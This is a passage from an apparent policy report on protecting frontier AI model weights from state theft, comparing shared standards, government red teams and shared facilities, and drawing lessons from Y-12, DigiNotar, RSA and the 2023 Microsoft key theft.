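The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group behind the draft SL5 standard, comes closest to producing a shared design. In the talk *Security*, the group's leader, Thiergart (2025), said it had about 40 people from across the industry. By March 2026 its technical track alone had 100 people. In the draft, Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, among other contributors. Their involvement doesn't commit either company to the standard, but it shows that competitors are willing to work on a common one. According to MATS, a research training programme, the group is now building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers.

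The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives the task force's mission as making it possible for US developers to "activate SL5 within 3-6 months of choosing to do so". The task force does not expect companies to work at SL5 now. To meet that timeline, a developer would need to have suitable buildings, suitable chips and vetted staff before it made the choice, because these are slow to arrange. In the months after choosing, it could move the weights into the enclave, cut outside connections and get researchers used to the new tools.

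This postpones most of the slowdown in research but leaves the weights exposed during the changeover. If a state has a 30% chance of stealing them in a year at the old level of security, it has about a 9% chance in three months and 16% in six. An intruder already inside might also hurry once the changeover begins. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, on the present path, SL5 will probably arrive only after AI can automate AI research, the stage the standard is mainly meant for.

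When there are several developers, each also has reason to wait for the others to activate SL5, because doing so slows a company's own research while its rivals carry on. The companies or a government could set a trigger in advance, such as having every company activate SL5 as soon as any of them has a model that passes a set test. Without a trigger, every company could leave a shared design unused.

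In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes that the US government pay for much of the preparation. Nevo helped write RAND's study of weight security and wrote this plan for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank. The White House would lead a national effort over two to three years to develop the tools for SL5, without requiring anyone to use them yet. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop ways to rewrite insecure software and to prove that programs are free of certain flaws. The Commerce Department would trace where AI hardware comes from and who could tamper with it on the way. The government would also share some of its own technology for protecting hardware from tampering, which it has been reluctant to do.

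All of this is reusable, so a company that paid for it would also be paying on behalf of its rivals, which makes the case for public money strong. The rest of IFP's plan involves people and buildings, where it matters much more how the government and the companies divide the work.

### Four ways to divide the work

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who gets new access | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
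| Companies and government share information | Each company for its reports, taxpayers for intelligence | Nobody | Companies hide breaches, or warnings arrive too late |
| A common mandatory standard | Companies | Inspectors, to the defences but not the weights | Companies pass inspections without being secure |
| Government services inside company sites | Taxpayers for the officials, companies for the repairs | Officials and red teams, at every company | There are too few specialists, or one of them is a spy |
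| A government-run facility for several companies' weights | Taxpayers for construction, companies probably for use | The facility's guards and operators | One break-in exposes several companies |

A government could combine these, and the later ones would hardly work without the information sharing in the first row.

### Sharing information

Information sharing works best against a thief who tries the same trick on one company after another. In its stock market filing, quoted by Constantin, Anthropic says it expects people to keep applying for jobs there under false identities. An applicant Anthropic catches can apply to OpenAI the next week. If Anthropic shares the false name, invented employers and photograph, OpenAI can check its own applicants against them.

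Suppose a thief tries one technique on five developers in turn. Each attempt has a 20% chance of success and a 30% chance that the developer detects it, and otherwise nothing happens. If the developers don't warn each other, the chance of at least one theft is 67%. If the first to detect an attempt warns the others and they block the technique at once, the chance falls to 39%. A sole developer facing the same five attempts would also have a 39% risk, because it would learn from its own logs, so perfect sharing would make five developers as safe as one against this kind of attack.

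Sharing is slower in practice, and it doesn't help against a thief who attacks all five companies on the same day. Companies may also keep quiet about a breach because reporting it can upset customers, lead investors to sue and show rivals where the company is weak. OpenAI didn't go to the police after the 2023 breach of its staff forum. A law could protect companies that report promptly by limiting how courts and regulators may use what they disclose.

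Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and its members agreed in 2025 to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Because the forum is an industry body, it can't compel a member to report a breach, and it can't give members a government's secrets.

Those secrets are the most valuable thing companies lack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that developers have no access to the classified threat intelligence that governments hold. Mehta reports that Brianna Rosen, the former White House official who has studied both companies' security, wants the US government to give them classified threat assessments and specialist expertise. Under Nevo's plan, intelligence agencies would collect information specifically about threats to AI developers, report on it regularly and in emergencies, and speed up clearances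 so that key employees could read it.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered a narrower kind of sharing in *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), Executive Order 14409. The order directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with the NSA, the cyber defence agency CISA and willing companies. The clearinghouse is to find and verify software flaws and coordinate repairs. Developers benefit because they use much of the same software as everyone else, but learning about these flaws does not help them detect a spy among their research staff.

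### A common mandatory standard

A standard is most useful for the weakest holder. In an earlier illustration, bringing the one careless company up to the level of the four careful ones cut the chance of at least one theft from 43% to 23%. Advice alone may not get the careless company to improve, which supports Anne Neuberger's call for compulsion.

A mandatory standard would need an agency to write the rules, a law or contract to specify which models they cover, inspectors to check each site, and penalties severe enough to deter violations. By late 2026 the United States had begun work on the rules. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 2025 called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres, and NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a joint draft with CAISI, is part of the response.

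The draft covers only the computing environment. It leaves the perimeter, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and personnel to a related initiative, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a client note by the law firm Wiley Rein. Companies most need a government's knowledge in these areas, and other groups are working on some of them. The agenda of a workshop that NIST (2026) held in July includes a framework for a data centre security standard from CAISI, an SL3 standard from RAND and the SL5 group's proposals for rooms that stop electronic eavesdropping.

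The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that existing standards, except those for classified work, rarely protect sufficiently against such eavesdropping. It recommends adding AI-specific requirements to a proven standard instead of writing a new one. Companies that already meet that standard would then have less to change, and inspectors would already know most of the rules.

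The draft is voluntary, but Wiley Rein notes that earlier NIST publications became conditions of federal contracts and expects that this one may too. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a stricter approach, under which developers would have to tell the government how they protect their weights and training runs, and a run that broke the rules should stop. Trump's order, by contrast, does not authorize compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

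Deciding which models a rule covers is difficult too. Under the order, the director of the NSA designates "covered frontier models" using a classified test of their hacking ability. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets the threshold and judges who has crossed it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory check the assessments. These centres don't depend on developers for money, and they already have secure buildings and technical staff. For the same reasons, they could also inspect weight security. At present, a developer whose model is designated "covered" doesn't have to protect its weights any better.

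Companies would have to pay to meet a mandatory standard themselves, and small developers may not be able to afford it. In the example of shared design costs, meeting the standard would cost a company $540 million if it worked alone and $140 million if it used a shared design. A government that required SL4 or SL5 without providing designs might therefore drive out smaller developers and unintentionally leave model weights concentrated among a few companies.

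Inspectors could also miss a great deal. They can check that a company has a rule requiring two people to approve access, but they can't tell in one visit whether the second person reads the requests. Their reports would describe the weak points of every developer in the country, so the inspectorate would need excellent security.

### Government specialists inside company sites

Besides setting rules, a government can help developers defend themselves against other states. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* concludes that companies would need help from intelligence and security agencies to be secure against a state, especially at the high end of SL4 and at SL5. Under IFP's plan, the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would test the most important AI systems four times a year by attacking them as a hostile state would, using unknown software flaws,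 break-ins and deception. They would sometimes start with an employee's login, to test the defences against insiders. Companies would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly.

A commercial red team can't imitate a state as well as a government team can, because it lacks a state's tools. But its testers also don't have a government official's other loyalties. An agency that spies abroad using a software flaw unknown to the software's maker may prefer not to tell a developer about it, since the developer would want the maker to fix it for everyone, including the agency's targets.

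Staff time is the main limit on how many companies an agency can help. If each exercise takes six weeks and a team can work 45 weeks a year, one team can easily run the four exercises a year that one developer needs. Five developers need three teams, and ten need six. A country may have only a few teams that are good enough, and the armed forces and power companies want them too.

Cleared staff are a similar bottleneck. The government usually grants clearances only to citizens and can take many months to do so, while AI companies recruit researchers from all over the world. A company might therefore have to take access away from some of its best researchers because of their nationality, or wait most of a year before a new one could start. In the earlier comparison, 40 employees at each company could reach the weights, so five companies would have 200 people to clear and a sole developer would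 have 40. A vetting agency could handle either number.

IFP proposes that CISA and the Pentagon's vetting agency design separate screening for AI staff that balances security with fast hiring. It cites the rules for nuclear power plants as a precedent and accepts that employment law might have to change. Thiergart and colleagues have drawn up a private scheme with five grades of vetting but leave open whether any private scheme is enough for SL5.

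*AI Security Priorities* argues that companies shouldn't bear a disproportionate share of the cost of measures that mainly protect national security, and notes that successful partnerships often have contracts of more than 20 years. A developer would want that kind of assurance before rebuilding a data centre to suit an agency, because the agency's priorities may change after the next election.

### What the NSA does in late 2026

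The NSA already works closely with frontier developers, but mostly to find out what their models can do. Under the executive order, a company can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners. *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the administration has since completed the framework for this early access. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in August that the agency had a key role in the tests, though its deputy director didn't say which companies were taking part.

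The agency's influence seems to go further than the order. VandeHei (2026) reported on 6 December, in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Wheatley (2026) reports in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* that the agency is considering tighter restrictions.

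One fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work, and VandeHei notes that the labs handle their own security. The government's known response was to ask the companies to stop that work. It may also have secretly helped them guard what they already had, but no public account from 2026 describes NSA teams protecting weights inside companies, the arrangement IFP proposes.

A company that wanted such help might not know whom to ask. IFP's plan involves the Pentagon, the Commerce and Energy departments, CISA, DARPA and several intelligence agencies. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) reports that Trump announced another agency, AI Force, in September, and VandeHei mentions a Super Intelligence Task Force under the Director of National Intelligence. A sole developer could put a liaison officer in each of these offices, but five developers would compete for the same officials' time.

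### A government building for several companies' weights

The last part of IFP's plan is a set of government-owned data centres. CAISI and the Defense and Energy departments would first study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible. The government would then build small prototypes that could run finished models but not do pre-training. These would normally serve government customers. In an emergency, a company that discovered after training that its model would be dangerous if stolen could move the weights to a prototype. Full-scale facilities would come later and cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would run them through partnerships with companies, as it does its national laboratories.

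Companies have brought model weights into government facilities before. The blog post *The classified frontier* (2026) describes an OpenAI representative arriving at Los Alamos in May 2025 with armed guards and locked metal briefcases that held the weights of OpenAI's o3 model. The laboratory's Venado supercomputer is on a classified network with no outside connection, so someone had to carry the files in.

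OpenAI was selling o3 to the public at the time, so the delivery to Los Alamos added another copy to protect. A government facility makes a model safer from theft only if the company deletes or locks up its other copies. That is nearly impossible for a model with millions of customers, because a building with no outside connection can't serve them. The facility would suit a model that a company uses only for its own research, as Anthropic does with Model 2. Theft of these models would also do the most harm, and developers may keep more of them as AI takes over AI research.

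Government facilities aren't automatically secure. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) says officials suspect that hackers tied to China got into several agencies' systems, including sensitive networks that the CIA and FBI use. A purpose-built SL5 facility should be much harder to enter than an office network, even a sensitive one, but companies would still have good reason to ask for evidence of its security before handing over their best models.

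### Separate keys and operators

If five companies put their weights in one building, a thief needs to break into only one place to reach five models. The companies can limit the damage by sharing the building but not the keys:

1. Each company encrypts its weights before they arrive.
2. The company and the facility each hold half of the key, so neither can decrypt the weights alone.
3. Each company has its own hall, network and administrators, and nobody's login works in two halls.
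4. The processors decrypt the weights in protected memory, and only while both halves of the key are available.

Invented figures can illustrate the effect. Suppose a top-priority state operation has a 10% chance of succeeding against a company's own site and a 5% chance of getting into the better-protected shared facility. With separate keys for each company, a thief inside the shared facility has only a 20% chance of getting each company's weights. The state mounts one operation per site, which means five if the companies use separate sites and one if they share a facility.

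| | At least one model stolen | All five stolen |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate sites | 41% | 0.001% |
| One facility, one set of keys | 5% | 5% |
| One facility, separate keys and operators | 3.4% | 0.002% |

The shared facility has a much lower chance of any theft, partly because the state attacks it only once. If the state redirected all five operations to a facility with one set of keys, the chance would be 23%. The shared facility would be as risky as the five separate sites if the state launched 11 operations against it. A state might try that hard against a building known to hold every American frontier model, but top-priority operations are scarce, so it would have to give up many of them elsewhere.

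Separate keys are much better at preventing the loss of all five models than the loss of one. If the models are equally good, the first theft does most of the harm, so the keys add only modest protection. They help more when one company is well ahead of the others, because a thief who has bribed the administrator of a weaker company still can't read the leader's weights.

The figures also assume that the companies' defences fail independently. The five would still share guards, a power supply and a vetting agency, and probably use the same kind of processor. A flaw in the processor's protected memory would expose all five models, whoever held the keys. Using equipment from different suppliers reduces this risk, and the SL5 draft requires it for the encryption devices that link sites. But each separate network, supplier and team of administrators reduces the savings from sharing a building.

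The same concern applies to the NSA's wish for access to all models. If the agency tests them remotely on the companies' own machines, it adds an access path at each company. If it keeps copies of the weights, it becomes a holder of every frontier model, with one set of employees and one network. The executive order requires appropriate protection against hackers and insiders for models that companies share this way, but the public can't tell which method the agency uses.

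### Liability and distrust

Before companies let officials in or move their weights off-site, they need to know who will pay if something goes wrong. A red team might crash a training run that costs millions of dollars a day. A government-vetted guard might turn out to be a spy. If the company has to bear such losses, its lawyers will advise it to refuse help. If the government bears all of them, the company has less reason to be careful. A contract could make the government responsible for its own staff and the company for weaknesses it had been told to fix.

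Distrust is harder to resolve by contract, and in 2026 relations between Washington and Anthropic gave both sides reason for it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a US directive issued ten days after the executive order had promised voluntary cooperation and three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5. The directive was based partly on a disagreement over a supposed flaw in the model's safeguards. Developers that have seen this may hesitate to tell an agency about their own weak points.

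In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Next Web reported in October that a federal appeals court had upheld the designation two to one and that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's statements.

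The case leaves room for cooperation. Anthropic still reported its encryption results to the NSA, and in December the White House publicised a joint statement on them by Anthropic and OpenAI. But the case weakens two of the four arrangements. Security rules that work through federal contracts have little effect on a company that the government won't buy from. In a shared facility with split keys, a developer could stop the government from running a model by withholding its half of the key, which is the kind of influence the Pentagon objected to. If the government held the whole key, the developer couldn't enforce limits on the model's use.

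The two sides could avoid part of this conflict by keeping military work out of the shared facility. It would then hold only models that companies use for their own research, and the government would guard the building but have no right to run the models. The companies would still have to trust the government to respect that limit once a model became important enough.

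## Earlier cases of keeping secrets in one place or many

Nobody can yet compare how often thieves steal weights from one holder and from many, but governments and companies have long had to decide how many places should hold other things that thieves want. The Manhattan Project's spies were employees with valid passes, so its fences did little to stop them. Four later cases are therefore better tests of guards, networks and suppliers. The United States moved its nuclear bomb material to fewer sites. The web came to rely on many organisations, each of which could vouch for any website. RSA and Microsoft each kept secrets that a great many customers depended on.

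### Bomb material at fewer sites

In 2007 the US Department of Energy kept enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium for a nuclear explosion at each of ten sites in eight states. GAO's *Securing U.S. Nuclear Material* (2007), an audit for Congress, describes the department's plan to cut this to five sites, mainly to save money. Security requirements had risen after the September 2001 attacks, and every site needed its own guards, fences and vaults. The department expected to spend $464 million between 2007 and 2014 on securing and storing the material at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. Keeping plutonium at the Hanford Site in Washington state would cost more than $800 million by 2018.

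Some sites were also harder to defend than others, which is the weakest-link argument for having fewer holders. The watchdog group POGO considered Livermore the greatest security threat of any US nuclear weapons site. POGO's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex* says that the laboratory held about a ton of weapons material, had seven million people living within 50 miles, and had a waiver from some security requirements.

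The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE that runs the weapons sites, cleared Sandia National Laboratories of high-security material first and says it finished seven months ahead of schedule. *Special nuclear material removed from Livermore* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2012) dates the Sandia clearance to 2008 and the announcement that Livermore's high-security material was gone to 21 September 2012. Other moves went slowly. About a fifth of Hanford's plutonium was in fuel rods 12 feet long, and the plans for the site that was supposed to receive it covered only standard containers. *Securing U.S. Nuclear Materials*, another audit, estimated that leaving the plutonium at Hanford would cost about $85 million extra a year.

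The published savings for Livermore are forecasts. In 2008, NNSA expected to save about $30 million a year on security, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the De-Inventory of Special Nuclear Material* (2012). The figure in the 2012 announcement, reprinted in the Los Alamos Daily Post's *NNSA Completes Removal of High Security Special Nuclear Material from LLNL*, was about $40 million. To keep guards from leaving before the material was removed, Livermore promised each of them $50,000 over three years. The bonuses came to about $15.2 million, enough for some 300 guards and about half the yearly savings forecast in 2008.

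A merger of AI developers could have the same problem, because the closing companies' security staff would have to protect the weights until the last day. In some ways, weights are easier to move than plutonium, since a developer can send them to another site overnight without a special container. But moving plutonium removes it from the old site, whereas a copied file remains on the old machines, in the backups and perhaps on a forgotten cluster. Livermore kept only a small quantity of nuclear material, and officials could check the amounts against its progress reports, while a merged AI project would have to search for copies that nobody had listed.

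### The break-in at Y-12

The Y-12 complex in Tennessee was one of the five sites that were supposed to keep their material, and it received some of Livermore's, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Livermore Completes De-Inventorying Effort* (2014). Y-12 spent about $150 million a year on security and had a reputation as one of the most secure places in the country. Early on 28 July 2012, less than two months before NNSA finished clearing Livermore, three peace protesters, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences at Y-12. They reached the building that holds most of the US stockpile of highly enriched uranium, according to POGO's *Y-12 Drops Ball on Security Upgrades*.

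The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) lists what went wrong:

- A fixed camera that covered the area had been out of service for about six months.
- A guard searched with a movable camera and missed the protesters, although they were in the picture.
- Another guard silenced an alarm without looking outside.
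- Guards heard hammering on the wall and assumed it was maintenance workers.
- The first officer to arrive noticed the protesters only when they walked up to the car to surrender.

The protesters defaced the outside of the building but did not get in or take any uranium. The break-in shows that Y-12 was bad at noticing intruders, but not whether its walls and locks would have stopped trained attackers or whether armed guards would have arrived in time.

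The causes matter more for AI than the details. In December 2011 NNSA had told Y-12 to plan for a smaller security budget, mainly because the area to protect had changed and the technology had improved. The guards' employer then stopped the nightly patrols inside the site and later planned to cut 70 jobs. Meanwhile, an $85 million programme to install better equipment had taken workers away from repairing the old equipment. When an organisation guards fewer places, its managers may take the savings instead of spending them on the places that remain. Anyone who expects a merged AI project to be better protected because it has more money per site is assuming that its managers won't take the savings.

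Y-12's federal supervisors had also rated it highly, based on reports that drew on the contractors' assessments of themselves. The Inspector General showed that this was wrong partly by comparing Y-12 with Pantex, a weapons plant in Texas. Pantex classed its cameras as critical equipment, and DOE required work on critical repairs to begin within 24 hours. Y-12 had put its cameras in a lower category, so their repairs could wait. If Y-12 had been the only site, the investigators could not have made this comparison. Inspectors could make similar comparisons if there were five AI developers, or even two.

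After the break-in, DOE sent a team to examine the guards' knowledge and skills. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) confirmed that the written test and its answers had leaked. A government that put several companies' weights in one shared facility would need inspectors who did not rely on the facility's operators for information about its security.

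### How one certificate authority endangered every website

When a browser connects to a bank, the bank's server presents a certificate, a digital document that ties the bank's web address to an encryption key. A company called a certificate authority signs the document to vouch for it. Browser makers keep a list of authorities they trust, and in 2011 a browser would normally accept a certificate from any of them for any website. A thief who wanted to impersonate Google could therefore break into any authority on the list, instead of Google or the authority it used.

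The thief found DigiNotar, a Dutch company. The security firm Fox-IT investigated the breach, at first for DigiNotar and then for the Dutch government as well. Its team, Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012), in *Black Tulip*, reconstructed the main events of that summer:

1. On 17 June an intruder broke into DigiNotar's public web servers.
2. On 1 July the intruder reached the protected part of the network, which had no direct connection to the internet, by tunnelling through other compromised machines.
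3. On 10 July the intruder issued the first false certificate.
4. On 19 July DigiNotar discovered the breach. It revoked the false certificates it knew about and hired investigators.
5. On 28 August somebody publicly posted a false certificate for Google that DigiNotar had missed.

An attacker had already used that certificate for weeks to intercept traffic meant for Google. Fox-IT counted 298,140 internet addresses among the victims, 95% of them in Iran. The count is only a rough guide to how many people were affected, since several people can share an address and one person can use several.

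DigiNotar kept the servers that issued certificates in a physically secure room and divided its network into 24 segments. But the firewall between the segments had many exceptions, and the intruder took over all eight issuing servers. DigiNotar kept most logs on the same servers, where the intruder could alter them. Fox-IT found 531 false certificates and could not tell whether there were more.

The signing keys were in a separate hardware device, and Hoogstraaten and colleagues describe the intruder using them there rather than taking them. An enclave for model weights has the same limitation. It can stop an intruder from copying the model, but an intruder who controls the machines around it may still be able to run the model. The device did offer some protection, because it could sign only after an employee activated the right key with a smartcard. The smartcard for one key, which signed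 certificates used in card payments, had reportedly stayed in a vault throughout. If so, the intruder could not have used that key, even after compromising the server that relied on it. A developer could protect an old or unreleased model in the same way, by keeping its decryption key offline until someone needs it.

The breach is the clearest real example of a weakest link. Google's users in Iran would have been exposed even if every other authority had had perfect security. One of the intruder's scripts contained a signature that investigators had seen after a breach at another authority, Comodo, in March. Signatures can be faked, but this one suggests that the same person breached both authorities. A thief could similarly move from one AI developer to another if several had equally good models.

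The comparison is too pessimistic about dispersed AI developers in one respect. Any authority on the list, however small or obscure, could issue a certificate for Google that browsers would accept, but a weak AI developer can lose only its own model, which may not be worth stealing.

Fear of ruin also did too little to make DigiNotar careful. iTnews' *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch Govt* reports that the Dutch government withdrew its trust in the company's certificates and that DigiNotar went bankrupt in September 2011. DigiNotar was a small company and could lose no more than it had, which was much less than the harm to its victims. Its collapse at least removed a weak authority from the system, and software makers could stop their programs from accepting its certificates. Shutting down a careless AI developer after a theft would not disable the stolen model.

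### Stealing from a supplier to reach its customers

RSA's SecurID tokens are small devices that display a regularly changing number. An employee types the number along with a password, so a stolen password alone is not enough to log in. Each token calculates its numbers from a secret, and anyone who knows the secret can calculate them too. In early 2011 RSA had more than 70% of the market for this kind of login and had shipped about 25 million devices, according to Dark Reading's *RSA Breach Leaves Customers Bracing For Worst*.

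In an open letter on 17 March 2011, RSA told its customers that it had suffered an extremely sophisticated attack, but did not say exactly what the attackers had taken. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board has since said that they took the secret keys that generate the codes on RSA's tokens. In June RSA confirmed that someone had used the stolen data to try to break into Lockheed Martin, a major US defence contractor, as IT Pro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* (2011) reports.

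RSA then offered new tokens to the customers it thought most at risk. Lockheed alone replaced 45,000, according to Dark Reading's *RSA Offers SecurID Token Replacement For Customers In Wake Of Lockheed Hack*. The finance chief of EMC, RSA's parent company, said EMC spent $66 million on replacing tokens and monitoring customers' transactions (Infosecurity Magazine, *EMC spends $66 million to clean up RSA SecureID*).

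RSA kept secrets that helped to protect all its customers, even though they were separate organisations with their own security teams. A count of customers would therefore have made the arrangement look more dispersed than it was. AI developers that share a supplier run the same risk that one breach could endanger them all, and a thief might attack the supplier precisely because the developers themselves are well defended. Arthur Coviello, RSA's executive chairman, made this point about his own company in his *Written Testimony* (2011) to a House committee, saying that attackers increasingly break into one organisation in order to attack another.

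The outcome was much milder than the number of tokens suggests. By October RSA knew of only one attack that had used the stolen data, and Lockheed had reported that it failed. Other victims may have stayed quiet or noticed nothing, and RSA had an interest in a reassuring account. Even so, the damage may well have been limited, because the tokens were only one of several defences. A thief who could predict the numbers still needed a password and had to avoid being noticed. A shared supplier exposes every developer at once only if its failure is enough to let a thief reach the weights. For example, a flaw in the login devices would leave the limits on outgoing data in place, but a flaw in the chips that keep the weights encrypted might leave no other defence.

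RSA caught the attackers while they were still in its systems, which was unusual. In 86% of the breaches in a Verizon study that Coviello cited, the victim learned of the breach from an outsider. The attackers still got RSA's data out, and nearly three months passed between the open letter and the offer of new tokens. RSA had that much time because a stolen secret becomes worthless once the customer gets a new token, provided nobody has used it first.

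### One key to almost every mailbox

Microsoft was one of the richest companies in the world in 2023, with more than a billion customers. In May and June of that year, Storm-0558, a hacking group that investigators connect to the Chinese government, read email that Microsoft hosted for 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred".

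The group had one of Microsoft's signing keys. When someone logs in to an online service, a login system issues a token, a digital pass that other programs accept as proof of identity, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone who has the key can forge other people's tokens without knowing their passwords. The stolen key dated from 2016 and should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software made business and government mailboxes accept it too. With both, the group could open almost any account on Microsoft's Exchange Online email service.

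Microsoft could have avoided this by retiring the key in March 2021, as it had planned. It had been replacing its consumer keys by hand, but stopped after that process caused a major outage in 2021. It had no alarm for keys that were too old, and it had not yet extended the automatic key replacement in its business systems to the consumer side. Fixing these problems would have cost little by the company's standards, so the case is good evidence that a wealthy holder can still leave a critical secret badly protected.

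The Board could say this with confidence because it had also talked to Microsoft's competitors. Google keeps a record of most of the passes it issues, so a forged one has no entry to match. Amazon gives each user separate keys, and a signed request authorises only one action. Oracle requires a separate pair of keys for each customer. Google had rebuilt its system after Chinese hackers broke into it in 2009, and the Board found that the other big cloud companies had also learned from that attack. Because there were several companies, the investigators could point to better designs, as they could with Pantex in the case of Y-12. But Microsoft had not adopted those designs on its own, although the 2009 attack was famous throughout the industry.

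An AI developer could copy only part of what Microsoft's competitors do. When every customer has a separate key, the theft of one key exposes only that customer, but a thief who gets the key for one of a developer's 30 sites has the whole model, because each site holds a complete copy. Separate keys can still stop a thief who has stolen an old model from getting a new one.

The intrusion also shows a risk of mergers. Microsoft bought a small networking company, Affirmed Networks, in 2020 and gave one of its engineers access to the corporate network. According to Microsoft, Storm-0558 had probably compromised that engineer's computer before the purchase. In 2021 the group used that computer to enter Microsoft's network and look for information about login systems. Microsoft suspects this is connected to the theft of the key but has no direct evidence. The Board advises large companies to check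 for intruders in any business they acquire, and notes that attackers may target a small company between the announcement of a deal and its completion. A government that merged five AI labs would be connecting five networks, any of which might already contain an intruder. For at least the first few months, the merged project could be less secure than the best of the five labs had been.

The case also bears on whether attackers seek out central holders. Google linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to the group behind both the 2009 attack and the RSA theft. If the link is right, one group has spent more than a decade attacking companies that hold the keys to other people's systems. Such a group would probably be interested in a sole AI developer, but it might be just as interested in a cloud company that served five developers. It attacked more than two dozen companies in 2009, so it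 evidently doesn't need a single target to find an attack worthwhile.

### How the victims found out

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion in June 2023. The department had paid extra for detailed logs of who opened which mailbox, and its staff had written their own alarm for unusual access. Few if any other victims had those logs. Microsoft told the Commerce Department a week later, after the group had been reading mail there for more than two weeks. Nine months after the discovery, Microsoft was still investigating 46 theories and did not know how or when the group had stolen the key, and it no longer had the logs that might have shown this.

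Like the State Department, an AI developer that rents computers from a cloud company can notice an intruder at that company only if its contract gives it the logs and its staff read them. A developer that owns all its data centres has no such customer, so nobody outside would notice a mistake in its monitoring.

Storm-0558 gave itself away by using the key on Microsoft's own systems. A thief who runs a stolen model on private machines never has to contact the developer again. The developer can notice only the theft itself, or, with luck, somebody selling the model or using it carelessly. The difference becomes clearer if the things that thieves took, or might have taken, are set side by side:

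| What a thief takes | How the owner can notice | Whether the owner can make it useless |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium or plutonium | Some of it is missing from the store | No, but police can seize it |
| Access to a certificate authority's keys | Logs, or someone sees a false certificate | Yes, by revoking certificates |
| The secrets behind login tokens | Logs, or a failed attack on a customer | Yes, by replacing the tokens |
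| A signing key | Logs, or someone notices forged passes | Yes, by revoking the key |
| Emails | Logs | No |
| Model weights | Logs, or the model turns up elsewhere | No |

Model weights are more like the emails than the key. Microsoft cancelled the key within days of learning that something was wrong, and Storm-0558 almost immediately had to return to phishing for passwords. But the State Department couldn't take back the 60,000 emails that Storm-0558 had copied. The originals were still in its mailboxes, so counting them would not have revealed the theft.

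For weights, then, detection is useful mainly if it comes before the thief has finished copying. Storm-0558 had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. In that time, a thief could copy a two-terabyte model at about 4.4 megabits per second, which is slower than many home internet connections. A developer that expects to take as long as Microsoft's customers did to notice an intruder would have to keep outgoing traffic below that rate. A response within a day of the first alarm, as happened at the State Department, would be too late if the alarm came after six weeks.

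### Why four failures can't give a rate

Three of these failures happened at a place or company that concentrated something valuable, and only DigiNotar was one of many equal holders. But these cases are well known because something went wrong, so the count doesn't show that concentration fails three times as often. Suppose that 2 out of 100 concentrated arrangements fail in a decade, and 40 out of 100 dispersed ones. Someone who looked for two famous failures of each kind would find them, but couldn't tell from them that the failure rates differed.

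Official inquiries make the selection bias worse, because governments investigate large failures, and a failure at a central holder is more likely to be large. The Cyber Safety Review Board reviews major incidents, so it had reason to examine a key that could open almost any Exchange Online mailbox. If a burglar steals one small company's files, there will probably be no public report. The documents therefore overrepresent failures at big central holders.

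To estimate a breach rate, researchers would need a list of every certificate authority or nuclear store, the number of years each had operated, and a full count of breaches, which is impossible to get because some go unnoticed. At least two certificate authorities, Comodo and DigiNotar, were breached in 2011, but whether that is a high rate depends on whether there were ten authorities or hundreds. The Inspector General called the Y-12 break-in unprecedented, which suggests that such events were rare at a handful of heavily guarded sites. This is weak evidence about theft by employees, who don't need to break in.

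Successes also leave fewer documents behind. Nobody can now steal a bomb's worth of plutonium from Livermore because it has been removed, but no inquiry will ever establish how many thefts that prevented.

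## Models for dividing defence among few or many targets

Known break-ins can't show whether one holder is safer than many, so another approach is to model how a calculating attacker would respond to each arrangement. Economists, political scientists and military planners have built such models, mostly for battlefields, power grids and terrorism. In most of them, a defender with more targets to protect does worse, all else being equal. With frontier AI, however, each target may also be worth less to a thief when there are more of them, because an AI model may be less valuable if others are equally capable.

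### Colonel Blotto games

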